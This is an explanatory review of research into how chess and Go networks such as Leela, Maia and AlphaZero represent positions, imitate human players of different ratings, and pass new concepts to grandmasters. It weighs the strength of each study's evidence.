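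The researchers guessed what some features meant from the positions that activated them most, then wrote each guess as a rule and checked it with software. These are some of the results.

| Proposed meaning | Layer and part | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 0, feed-forward | 100% | 100% |
| Own pawn | 0, feed-forward | 100% | 100% |
| Squares an opponent's rook defends along its row | 0, attention | 99.3% | 23.8% |
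| Squares own bishop can reach | 8, attention | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 1, feed-forward | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Destination of the most probable move | 14, feed-forward | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Starting square of the most probable move | 14, feed-forward | 88.0% | 1.7% |

Three chess players, rated from over 1000 to over 2100, also scored features from 1 to 5 without knowing their type. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 for how consistently they responded to the same thing, compared with 3.73 for attention features and 2.05 for ordinary single units of the network. The players also rated both kinds of sparse feature as more complex, at 2.25 for transcoder features and 2.54 for attention features, compared with 1.45 for single units. The attention features might have scored higher if the players had seen which squares the information came from.

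Low recall means the proposed meaning is too broad. The feature for starting squares was active on only 1.7% of the squares that fit its description. Presumably it responds to one particular kind of starting square and other features handle the rest. Researchers call this division of a concept among several features feature splitting. Ablating such a feature doesn't remove the concept from the network, and finding it inactive doesn't show that the concept is absent. Precision has to be judged against how common the property is. A precision of 67% is impressive for a rare event like a threat of mate, but would mean little for a property that half of all squares have. The published table covers only about 20 features that the researchers could interpret, so we can't tell from it how many of the half million features have a clear meaning.

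The replacements are also imperfect copies. For every part, the average size of the error was less than 30% of the average size of the output, and the replacement explained more than 60% of the variance. The two figures differ because variance excludes whatever is the same in every position, which is easy to copy. In the worst cases, up to 40% of what varies between positions could be missing. The fit was poorest for attention in the middle layers, around where researchers testing for look-ahead have found information passing between squares. Lin and colleagues made their interventions in the original network, so copying errors didn't build up from layer to layer. But if the copies miss an important computation, no feature will represent it.

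### Pathways and a missed mate

To trace a move, Lin and colleagues ablate each active feature one at a time and record how much the move's probability changes. They keep the features with the largest effects, then ablate these to see which later features they influence. They call the resulting map of connected features a reasoning pathway. On average, the top two moves in a position shared only 7% of their most influential features, though this was far more than the 0.17% expected by chance. The researchers describe this low overlap as parallel reasoning about different moves. However, some separation is to be expected because the output stage scores each move from its own starting and destination squares.

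One pathway involves a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by mate by the rook on h4, the same combination as in Jenner and colleagues' main example. Features for the rook's attack were active on h4, and an attention feature in the last layer carried information from there to g6. This supports the earlier evidence of look-ahead in a second Leela network, but for only one position.

The most detailed case is a position where White can mate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7. It rarely misses such mates, and solved 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles.

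Some of the interventions had the effects a chess player would expect. The mate works because a bishop on d3 supports the queen on h7 and Black's rook doesn't defend that square. Three attention features carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Cutting these links lowered the mate's probability from 28.8% to 23.4%. The researchers also copied the feature for the rook's defence from g7 to h7, as if the rook protected the pawn there, and the probability fell to 9.3%, as it should if the network takes account of the defender.

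A white pawn on g2 had a much larger and stranger effect. Removing it from the board raised the mate's probability to 91.7%, and ablating only the feature that detects it raised it to 90.6%. The researchers call this "defensive fixation" and argue that the pawn makes White's position look secure, which leads the network to play cautiously and miss the win.

Their figures allow another reading. When they ablated the pawn feature, the mate's score before conversion to a probability rose from 2.04 to 3.53. The scores of the two rival moves fell by much more, from 2.26 to −0.79 and from 1.95 to −2.24. Even if the mate's score had stayed the same, the rivals' lower scores would have raised its probability to about 72%. So the mate became more probable largely because the rivals' scores fell, and that fall may be reasonable if White's king really is in more danger without the pawn. The original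 fault may simply be that the network scored an immediate mate too low.

The intermediate steps of the proposed explanation are also poorly supported. Ablating the pawn feature reduced the activity of a feature for queen exchanges by 37%. The researchers take this to mean that the queen looks unprotected, which should encourage queen moves. Steering against the exchange feature raised the probability of both queen captures, but by only 3.6 and 2.0 percentage points. Ablating the pawn feature raised the probability of the capture that gives mate by 62 points and almost eliminated the other capture, so most of its effect must have come through something other than the exchange feature.

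### Two kinds of caution

Both studies attribute missed wins to excessive caution, but Sandmann and colleagues provide much stronger evidence. They chose a steering direction from ordinary positions, fixed its strength on one set of puzzles and recovered most of a separate set of more than 8,000 puzzles. Lin and colleagues explain one position, using interventions they chose after examining it. Their method gives more detail about which pieces and squares matter, but one case can't show how often the same thing happens.

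The two explanations also involve opposite changes in how the network treats the opponent's threats. Steering helped when it made the network give less weight to those threats. In the mate-in-one position, the network found the win after losing information about a pawn that protected its king, which should have made the threats look more serious. Both problems can occur in one position, but the mate-in-one case does not illustrate the problem that steering reduced. Reading the policy at each layer of BT4 would show whether the mate on h7 was ever the top move before the output, and therefore whether this is a forgotten puzzle.

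## Comparing networks with human players of different strengths

Researchers use different measures for how well a program plays and how closely its play resembles a person's, because a network can play worse without playing more like a human. For example, a network might miss a mate in one, whereas people tend to miss other things.

### Equal losses, different errors

Stockfish gives its evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The centipawn loss of a move is the evaluation after the engine's best move minus the evaluation after the move played, both from the point of view of the player who moved. Averaging this over all of a player's moves gives the average centipawn loss, a common measure of the quality of play. Move-matching accuracy, which measures how closely a program's play resembles human play, is the share of positions from human games in which the program's first choice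 is the move the person played.

Suppose Anna and Ben face the same ten level positions. Anna loses 30 centipawns on every move, while Ben finds the best move nine times and loses 300 centipawns once. To see what these losses cost, one can use the formula with which Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, convert an evaluation of c centipawns into a probability of winning:

1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

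| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Average centipawn loss | 30 | 30 |
| Largest drop in the probability of winning | 2.8 points | 25.1 points |
| Moves that cost at least 10 points | 0 | 1 |

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen et al., 2020) defines a blunder as a move that costs at least 10 points, so Ben blundered once and Anna never did. Their losses differ in every position, so they never chose the same move. If Ben were a program built to imitate Anna, its average loss would equal hers even though it never matched one of her moves.

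An engine's evaluation is an imperfect measure of human play because it is based on excellent play from both sides after the move. A move that works only if the player then finds five difficult replies may lose nothing by this measure, although most people would do better with a simpler move that loses 40 centipawns. The same centipawn loss also matters more in some positions than in others. For a player already ten pawns ahead, losing 300 centipawns lowers the probability of winning only from 97.5% to 92.9%. And the engine can be wrong, as Stockfish was about Leela's fortress.

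McIlroy-Young and colleagues partly addressed this problem by counting how often Lichess players won from positions with a given evaluation. This relates an advantage to results in human games, but the evaluation still comes from an engine.

### From weakened engines to Maia

Chess sites often create easier opponents by limiting how deep an engine searches. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested whether this also makes the engine play more like weaker humans. They used about 500,000 positions from each of nine rating bands on Lichess, from 1100 to 1900. Versions of Stockfish limited to depths from 1 to 15 matched between 33% and 41% of the human moves. All of them matched strong players better than weak ones, and the deepest versions predicted moves best at almost every level. Limiting depth therefore weakened the engine without reproducing the mistakes that weak players make. Versions of Leela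 from different stages of training matched at most 46% of the human moves, and each did about equally well at every human level.

The researchers then trained the nine original Maia networks, using Leela's general design. Each learned from 12 million human games in one rating band. Their best accuracies were between 51% and 53%, and each network was most accurate at or near the level it had trained on. Adding a search of only ten rounds lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because even a small search finds things that people overlook. Maia also predicted blunders better than Leela did.

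Because the nine networks were trained separately, their predictions were not very consistent with one another. For example, they might predict that players rated 1200 and 1400 find the right move but players rated 1300 blunder. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that receives both players' ratings, sorted into 11 categories. Convolutional layers first process the position without using the ratings. The ratings then change the attention queries in two transformer blocks, so the network can weight the same features of a position differently for different players.

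Maia-2 predicted 53.3% of human moves, averaged over three groups of players, compared with 51.4% for the best single Maia network. The larger change was in consistency across ratings. In 27% of the test positions, its probability for the correct move rose at every step up in rating, compared with about 1% for the separate networks. Changing the player's own rating changed the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, compared with up to 6% for the opponent's rating. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, because some traps may catch experienced players more often than beginners, who don't know the usual move that leads into them.

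### Maia-3 and its attention

Monroe and colleagues built Maia-3 on Chessformer, the transformer design that also strengthened Leela. They trained it on Lichess blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025, sampled so that all skill levels were about equally common. The test set has 884,049 positions from blitz games played in 2022. They excluded the first ten moves of each game, which are easy to memorise, and positions after a player's clock had fallen below 30 seconds. They mainly compared Maia-3 with Allie, an earlier system that reads the game as a list of moves.

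| System | Parameters | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |
| Maia-3, middle version | 23 million | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Allie, policy alone | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Original Maia network closest to the player's rating | 92 million for all nine | 51.6% |

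The margin of error is about 0.1 percentage points, so Maia-3's lead over Allie is too large to be sampling error. Its lead over Maia-2 reflects differences in training data and input as well as the new design. Maia-2 was trained on "rapid" games, which are slower than the blitz games in this test, and its input is only the current position. Maia-3's input also includes the previous seven positions, which raised the accuracy of its smallest version from 54.0% to 55.4%.

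Chessformer's main innovation is using a summary of the whole position to adjust its attention weights. For each pair of squares, the network adds a bias to the usual query-key score. To compute the biases, it compresses the position into a short list of numbers and uses them to mix learned 64-by-64 templates, with a different mixture for each attention head. When the researchers replaced this with two simpler ways of encoding where the squares are, the smallest version's accuracy fell to about 54.7%.

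Monroe and colleagues computed both parts of the score for 30,000 positions and measured how similar the patterns were. The biases for a given square were similar from one position to another (a correlation of 0.77), but those for different squares in the same position were unrelated (0.005). The query-key scores for a given square varied more between positions (0.23), but were similar across squares in the same position (0.82). So the biases mostly represent the geometry around each square, and the queries and keys mostly pick out the squares that matter in the current position. In one example, the biases for a white rook on c1 favour squares a rook's move away, while the query-key scores favour important pieces. Together they direct attention from the rook's square to a pinned black knight on c5.

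### Why no program can match every move

A program that predicts one move per position can't reach 100% accuracy on human games, because different players, and even the same player at different times, may choose different moves in the same position. If half of the players at a given rating choose move A in some position, 30% choose B and 20% choose C, the best prediction is A, which is right half of the time. The highest possible accuracy over a whole test set is the most popular move's share, averaged across positions, among players who fit the information the program is given.

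Nobody knows the limit on how accurately human moves can be predicted. Testers could estimate it from positions that many people have faced, but McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that these come almost entirely from the beginnings and ends of games. Monroe and colleagues infer from their results that accuracy levels off at around 50% for weaker players, because those players' moves are simple but inconsistent. Larger networks helped mainly with strong players, whose moves are more consistent but harder to work out. Giving the network earlier positions from the game helped mainly with weak players, probably because those positions reveal something about the individual.

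Accuracy also ignores how confident a prediction is. Giving A, B and C their true probabilities scores the same as giving A 99%. Perplexity uses the probability that the program gave to the move actually played. Roughly, it is the number of equally likely moves the program is choosing between, so lower is better. In the example, even the true probabilities would have a perplexity of 2.8. Tang and colleagues reported an average of 4.07 for Maia-2 and 4.67 for the best of the original networks.

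A program that predicts human moves as accurately as possible may still play unlike any one person. If the best move is also the most common choice, but only half of the players find it, the program plays it every time and so would be stronger than the people it predicts. Choosing moves at random according to the predicted probabilities would reintroduce their mistakes.

### Does a network set to play badly know less?

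Maia-2 predicts more mistakes when its input rating is low, although its weights stay the same. It might represent less about the position at low ratings, or it might represent just as much and use that information differently. Jiao and colleagues designed experiments to find out which.

Researchers collected about 1.15 million positions in which the move predicted for the lowest rating was a blunder, but the prediction changed to the best move at some higher rating and stayed correct at every rating above that. They also wrote rules that let software check the current board for 172 concepts. Of these, 128 cover whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders, with one concept for each side on each of the 64 squares. The others cover the safety of kings and queens, forks, pins, and features such as connected rooks. In 93.6% of the positions, the high-rating move dealt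 with at least one concept that the low-rating move did not.

Linear probes for these concepts were on average 96.0% accurate after the first transformer block and 95.9% after the second. Probe accuracy for a typical concept varied by only about half a percentage point across the 11 rating settings. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate at the lowest, so the network stores the concepts in much the same form across rating settings.

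Maia-2's design makes some of this stability likely. Its convolutional layers never receive the ratings, so their output for a given position is the same at every rating. The transformer blocks add to this output rather than replacing it, so information such as whether a rook is under attack could easily remain readable.

Other concepts seem to depend on the rating. Tang and colleagues probed the same network in 2024 and found that Stockfish's overall evaluation became easier to read at higher ratings, but whether a player has both bishops or can capture the queen did not. The last two are also among the 172 concepts, so the studies agree where they overlap. *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* reports that many concepts are easier to read in networks that imitate stronger players. The near-constant 96% therefore applies to facts about the current board,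 and may not extend to judgements about who is winning or what will happen next.

### Retraining the output layer

Jiao and colleagues then tested whether the activations at low ratings contain enough information to choose better moves. They retrained only the network's last layer, which turns 1,024 activations into a score for each move and holds 8.2% of the parameters. They trained a separate version of this layer for each of 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, using the best move as the target at every rating, and tested each version on new positions.

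Another experiment used steering without changing any of the weights. It identified sparse features that tended to be active when a concept was present, and multiplied the activity of up to 20 of them by between 2 and 20. The table shows how often the network chose the best move.

| Rating setting | Original | Random features | Concept features | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
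| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

At the settings where the original network had chosen wrong moves, retraining reduced the average centipawn loss from 225 to 62 and the share of blunders from 52.5% to 8.0%.

The researchers kept only positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at its lowest setting, below 1100, so the 14.4% does not measure its usual accuracy for weak players. Its accuracy at that setting is zero by definition, and all the original network's correct moves in the top row of the table come from the next setting, 1100 to 1199.

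### Whether retraining reveals or teaches the answer

The new output layer was trained on the best moves for its training positions, so it may have learned the answers then. A high score afterwards doesn't by itself show that the network already represented them.

Jiao and colleagues' first reply is that a single linear layer can only combine what the activations already contain. This is true, and testing on new positions rules out memorised answers. But a layer with 1,024 inputs can learn combinations that the original network never used, so a good move from the trained layer doesn't necessarily show that the original network had already computed that move without playing it.

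They also trained output layers only on activations from the highest setting. These layers still chose the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band, so the gain didn't depend on fitting the activations found at low ratings. This is the most persuasive of the retraining controls because it shows that the activations at low and high ratings are similar enough for one output layer to work on both, although the layers still learned from the correct moves.

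Next, Jiao and colleagues tested each output layer on positions chosen for other concepts, to see whether training had simply produced a better player. It had not, since from the 1200–1399 band upwards the layers did worse on average than the original. They take this as evidence that each layer draws on knowledge of its own concept, but the result also points to a weakness in the experiment. In every position in the set for, say, a threatened piece on f3, the best move dealt with that threat. A layer trained on that set can learn to favour moves that save the piece on f3. In a normal game, the network must first assess whether the threat is what matters most, but the new layer did not have to learn this because the positions had been chosen so that it always was.

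Steering answers the objection better, although its effect is smaller. Multiplying a feature's activity can't create a feature that is absent. Amplifying random features raised accuracy only to 16.3%, even though the researchers used the same procedure to choose how many to amplify and by how much. Probe accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. But the researchers specified which concept to amplify, so here too the network had help identifying what was relevant.

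The experiments are therefore good evidence that Maia-2 retains useful information at low ratings. They don't show that it could play at the 82.8% level in ordinary games, or that the output layer is where it normally weakens its play. Jiao and colleagues point out that the output layer doesn't receive the rating. A useful further control would be to retrain the output layer of the original Maia network that imitates players rated 1100, since that network never trained on stronger players' games. If this also brought accuracy close to 80%, Maia-2's result would owe more to the retraining than to knowledge kept from imitating stronger players.

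### Higher ratings and deeper layers

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, examined the 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3. It has eight layers with 16 attention heads each. Litman ablated all 128 heads in turn at 19 rating settings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much each ablation changed the score of a chosen move. He then calculated the average layer at which this influence occurs:

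centre = Σ (layer × change in score) / Σ (change in score)

If the heads in layer 2 change the score by a total of 3 and those in layer 5 by a total of 1, the centre is (6 + 5) / 4 = 2.75. If the total for layer 5 grows to 3, the centre moves to 3.5, although layer 2 matters as much as before.

The main test used forks that attack the king and queen at once, in positions where the fork was the network's first choice at every rating. From a rating of 700 to 2500, the centre moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. For every piece, it moved deeper at each of the 18 rating steps. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating. Two later heads became four to eight times as influential for knight forks, and at 2500 they accounted for 30% of the total.

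At higher ratings, quiet moves also depended on deeper layers, so the shift isn't limited to tactics. Blunders shifted deeper too, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though they became less probable as the rating rose, so greater confidence in a move can't explain the shift. A separate test with the logit lens gave a consistent result, with the score for a fork reaching three quarters of its final value later in the network at higher ratings. Litman has only initial results for the other two sizes of Maia-3.

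### Whether the two findings conflict

The two findings are compatible because Jiao and colleagues measured whether information is present, while Litman measured which heads affect a move. A network could represent an attacked rook equally well at every rating, even if more of its later heads use that information at high ratings. This would fit the view that the rating changes how the network uses what it represents.

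Another possibility is that the later heads compute something missing at low ratings. The 172 concepts include forks already on the board, but Litman studied moves that create a fork. To find such a move, the network has to recognise a square from which the knight would attack both pieces. Nobody has reported whether probes can detect these squares equally well at all ratings.

The studies also differ in rating range and network design. Maia-2 puts everyone below 1100 into one category, but more than half of the shift that Litman found for knight, pawn and rook forks occurred between 700 and 1100. Maia-3 receives the ratings with its input, so it could process the position differently from the first layer. Running the 172 probes on Maia-3 at all 19 settings would show whether the stable result depends on Maia-2's design.

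### From networks to people

Neither study shows what happens in a beginner's mind. Maia-2 uses the same weights to predict the moves of beginners and experts, so training favors keeping information that experts use. A beginner, who has never had to predict an expert's moves, may leave a rook undefended because they didn't notice the attack, while the network may represent the attack and still predict the same mistake. Jiao and colleagues make this point about simulated students, whose errors can look realistic even if the program contains much more knowledge than a student would have.

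Litman notes that the shift to deeper layers resembles a finding by van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) that people plan further ahead as they gain expertise. But a deeper layer is a later stage of computation, which need not mean planning more moves ahead. In Litman's tests, the shift was no larger for mate-in-three puzzles than for mate-in-one puzzles, and it also occurred for moves that simply lose a piece.

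The network results can still suggest experiments with people. Researchers could show beginners positions where they had left a piece undefended and ask which pieces are under attack. Correct answers would suggest that the beginners could see the threat but failed to act on it, as Maia-2 seems to do at low ratings.

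## What expert players find in machine play and learn from it

Strong players study games played by chess and Go programs to judge the moves and improve their own play. They may notice ideas missing from any predefined list of concepts, and changes in their later play can show whether people are able to use those ideas.

### Move 37

The best-known example is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's March 2016 match against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge, which is higher than players usually make this kind of move. It surprised both Lee and the commentators. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) calls the move exceptionally strong and cites it as knowledge that only a machine had.

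According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022), AlphaGo put the chance that a human would play move 37 at 1 in 10,000. This estimates how unusual the move was, not how good it was. After 36 moves, about 325 points on the board are still empty. If 200 of them each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, their combined probability would be 2%, so a human would play one of these rare moves about once in 50 turns, and most of them would be mistakes.

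Move 37 may not be the reason AlphaGo won the game. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) evaluated the whole game with KataGo and found that AlphaGo's largest gain from a single move came at move 50. Lee played that move, so the gain probably came from his mistake. However, KataGo's evaluation already assumes good play, so it changes little after a strong move that KataGo predicted. A graph of the evaluation is therefore more useful for finding blunders than brilliant moves.

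People also singled out move 37 afterwards, from hundreds of moves in a five-game match, because it was surprising and AlphaGo won the game. They would probably have called an equally surprising move in a lost game a blunder.

Experts' surprise isn't a reliable sign of new knowledge. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (2019) recounts that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue astonished Garry Kasparov so much in 1997 that he accused its developers of cheating. Yet engines of that period used human chess knowledge and owed their strength to fast calculation. Ke Jie, the world's top Go player, lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017 and said that no human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go". That version was still far from perfect play, since it lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero a few months later.

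### AlphaZero's openings and human history

Experts can also follow how a program's play develops. McGrath and colleagues, who used probes to find many human concepts in AlphaZero, recorded its policy in opening positions throughout training and compared the changes with the history of top-level human games.

At the start of training, AlphaZero's policy gave similar probabilities to all 20 of White's possible first moves, and it then dropped most of them. Human play instead became more varied over time. Early players overwhelmingly began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and other first moves became common only later.

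This is evidence against the idea that every player must discover chess in the same natural order. But part of the contrast comes from the starting conditions. A network with random weights spreads its probabilities almost evenly across moves, so it can only become more selective, while human players learn from one another and begin with their teachers' habits. The comparison is also between one network's probabilities and the choices of many people, which can look varied even if each person always opens the same way.

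Vladimir Kramnik, the former world chess champion, compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero. In his view, the version with 32,000 training steps judged the pieces' value better than the one with 16,000. He thought that by 64,000 steps it understood king safety better and was readier to sacrifice material for an attack, and that by 128,000 it was better at telling which attacks would succeed. This order fits McGrath and colleagues' analysis of AlphaZero's value function, but Kramnik co-wrote the paper, and his assessment is an interpretation of games rather than a measurement. Because a stronger version wins more often, an observer can also mistake its wins for a better understanding of whatever decided them.

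Other players have learned from patterns in AlphaZero's finished games, such as its tendency to advance the pawns at the edges of the board. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues object in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) that people who study games this way mostly find ideas they already have words for.

### Finding concepts without naming them

Schut and colleagues therefore looked for concepts inside the network. They represent a concept as a direction v in the activations of one layer. If a position has activations z, the dot product v·z measures how strongly the concept is present. They concentrated on the last layer before the network splits into policy and value parts and on one layer in the policy part, each with 16,384 activations.

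To avoid simple ideas, the method starts only from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves.

1. AlphaZero runs its search, and the researchers take the line of play that it prefers, to a depth of five or ten moves.
2. From the same search tree, they take worse lines that branch off at different points. A line counts as worse if it has a clearly lower value or clearly fewer visits.
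3. They record the network's activations for the positions in all these lines.
4. They find the direction v with the smallest Σ|v| that satisfies the following condition for every step t and every worse line j:

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j)

Here z⁺ stands for the activations in the preferred line and z⁻ for those in a worse line. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line at every step. For a concept that AlphaZero avoids, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality reverses. As in the earlier probes, minimising Σ|v| keeps most weights at zero.

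A direction made up entirely of zeros would satisfy the condition, so the condition must also require a minimum difference. In an example with three activations and a minimum of 1, the preferred line's activations exceed a worse line's by (2, 1, 0) after one move and by (2, −1, 0.5) after the next. The best direction is then (0.5, 0, 0), which gives a difference of exactly 1 after each move. It gives no weight to the second activation, which is higher in the preferred line at first and lower later.

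The researchers tested the method on concepts that already had labels. On new positions, directions in the last shared layer satisfied the condition 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for concepts from Stockfish. Adding the direction for a strategic theme to the activations helped AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme, so at least some directions affect its moves.

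### Filters for teachability and novelty

The method can easily find a direction that fits one position but has no meaning in others, because it works with thousands of activations and only a few lines of play. Schut and colleagues therefore required each concept to be teachable to another network. For each direction, they collected prototypes, which are other positions where AlphaZero's preferred line satisfied the condition. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version's policy on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

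A control student, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved much less on the concept than a student trained on prototypes. The student trained on prototypes also improved on random positions, though less, so it had learned some general chess too. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and recorded the network's activations for both sets. From each set they computed basis directions, which can be combined to rebuild other directions. The novelty score of a concept v is

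(error when rebuilding v from human games) − (error when rebuilding v from AlphaZero's games)

They compared equal numbers of basis directions and kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts left by the first filter, so fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both.

A positive score shows that AlphaZero's games match the concept better than the human games do, but people may still know the concept. They may rarely reach positions where it applies, or may avoid it because it is too risky for someone who can't calculate as far. The researchers also report that AlphaZero's games span 8,269 independent directions in the last shared layer, compared with 7,857 for the human games. They treat this as a rough sign of extra concepts, but the difference could also come from unusual positions that involve no new idea.

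### Teaching four grandmasters

The last test checked whether people could learn the concepts. Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave took part. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. The results don't identify the players individually.

In the first phase, the players chose a move in each puzzle. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the main lines from its search. In the third, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages and the number of puzzles.

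| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +41.7 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25.0 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +16.7 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | +6.3 |

Together, the players improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. If every answer were independent and nothing had changed, a rise this large would occur about 2% of the time. But answers by the same player on the same concept are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than this. Grandmaster 1 accounts for almost half of the gain, and grandmaster 4 solved only one more puzzle than before.

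A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty, so the second set may simply have been easier. The players may also have learned what kind of answer to expect. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster could guess that the right move was often a quiet one that people tend to overlook, without learning any particular concept. The test on the student network controlled for general learning, and the test on people could have done the same by having some grandmasters study AlphaZero's lines for unrelated concepts before solving the same final puzzles. Giving half of the players the two sets of puzzles in reverse order would have dealt with differences in difficulty.

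The scores may miss some learning, because in the third phase the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which counted as wrong.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3 at once. AlphaZero first played it to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated it to e3. The pawn advance weakens Black's king, and in one line this makes a queen sacrifice work that would otherwise lose. The grandmaster called the idea clever. Strong players already know this way of provoking a pawn, but using it to prepare a sacrifice several moves later seems new. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept in the first phase and two of four in the third.

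Another puzzle shows why matching AlphaZero's move isn't always an improvement. In a drawn endgame, AlphaZero chose a pawn move that forces the draw immediately. A grandmaster objected that other moves also draw but give the opponent a chance to go wrong. Against a human, one of those moves would be a better choice. AlphaZero trained against itself, and that training didn't reward it for distinguishing between an easy draw and a difficult one.

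In the 2023 version of the study, Schut and colleagues state that the grandmasters' improvement shows the concepts are learnable. In the 2025 journal version, they write more cautiously that the results "suggest an improvement", which is about as strong a claim as results from four players can support.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Studies of whole populations include far more players, but researchers can't control what those players learn or from whom. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used a Go program to judge professionals' moves from before and after AlphaGo. They also recorded which moves hadn't appeared in earlier games. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) summarises their main result as a remarkable increase in opening innovation, together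 with better moves, in games from 2018 to 2021.

*Computers and chess masters* (2024) reports that Shin and colleagues found more novelty was associated with better decisions after the new programs appeared. The programs may have encouraged players to explore. But the same association would appear if players copied moves from a program, because those moves would be new to the human record and would score well when evaluated by a similar program. More novelty also doesn't necessarily mean more variety. If all professionals adopt the same new opening, their moves will differ from past play but be more alike. Cerioli and colleagues cite research that found players converging on fewer patterns.

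The timing of the improvement suggests that the programs helped cause it. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of decisions was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning came out. Quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a gain of two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones, as one would expect if they took up the new software more readily.

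The best evidence that AI programs cause Go players to improve comes from another study by Shin and colleagues, which included players in the South Korean army who had no access to the programs. These players did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The comparison helps rule out causes that affected everyone, such as new fashions in opening play. But the soldiers may also have had less time to practise or fewer strong opponents, which would have held them back even if the programs made no difference.

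Human play had also been growing more like that of the programs for a long time. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports on a program similar to AlphaGo Zero that replayed human games from the last 300 years. Human moves matched the program's more and more often over that period, with a steep rise after 2017. People had therefore found some of the same moves without help, and only the faster rise after 2017 is evidence that they learned from machines.

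### How fights across the board depend on one another

In October 2026, Cerioli and colleagues reported a different kind of change, in how closely the fights in a game are connected. Whether a group of stones in one corner is safe can depend on what happens elsewhere, and a player can settle such questions early or leave several open. The researchers call the amount of mutual dependence "strategic tension".

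To calculate it, they treat each connected group of stones and each contested area as a point in a network. KataGo estimates who will eventually own every part of the board. The researchers then add a stone at a random empty point and have KataGo estimate again. After several such trials, they calculate the strength of the link between i and j as

w(i,j) = e^(−d/L) · |average of Δ(i)·Δ(j)| · √(E(i)·E(j)) / 19

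Δ(i) is the change in ownership at i, so the link is strong if the added stones tend to affect i and j together. The first factor weakens the link as the distance d grows, and the scale L shrinks as the board fills. E depends on the number of empty points a group touches or the size of a contested area.

The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of all these strengths. Roughly, it is the factor by which a disturbance grows each time it passes along the links. For four fights whose links all have a strength of 1, the tension is 1 if the fights form two separate pairs and 3 if each fight is linked to all the others.

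The researchers used about 150 professional games from each four-year period since 1980, with a shorter final period that ended in 2026. For each period, they averaged the tension at each move across the games, then added up the averages for the first 200 moves. A straight line through the 12 totals accounts for 64% of their variation, with a p-value of 0.002. The total was fairly stable until 2007, rose from about 2008 to a peak in 2016–2019, and then settled above its old level. It came close to the level of Leela Zero, a Go program that learned by self-play.

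### Why the rise began before AlphaGo

AlphaGo can't have caused an increase that started eight years before its match with Lee. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the first successful programs using Monte Carlo tree search, such as Crazy Stone, appeared around 2006. But these programs were weaker than top professionals, who had little reason to imitate them. Other changes could have caused the increase, including online play, more contact between players from different countries, or a new generation of professionals. The mix of tournaments in the sample may also have changed.

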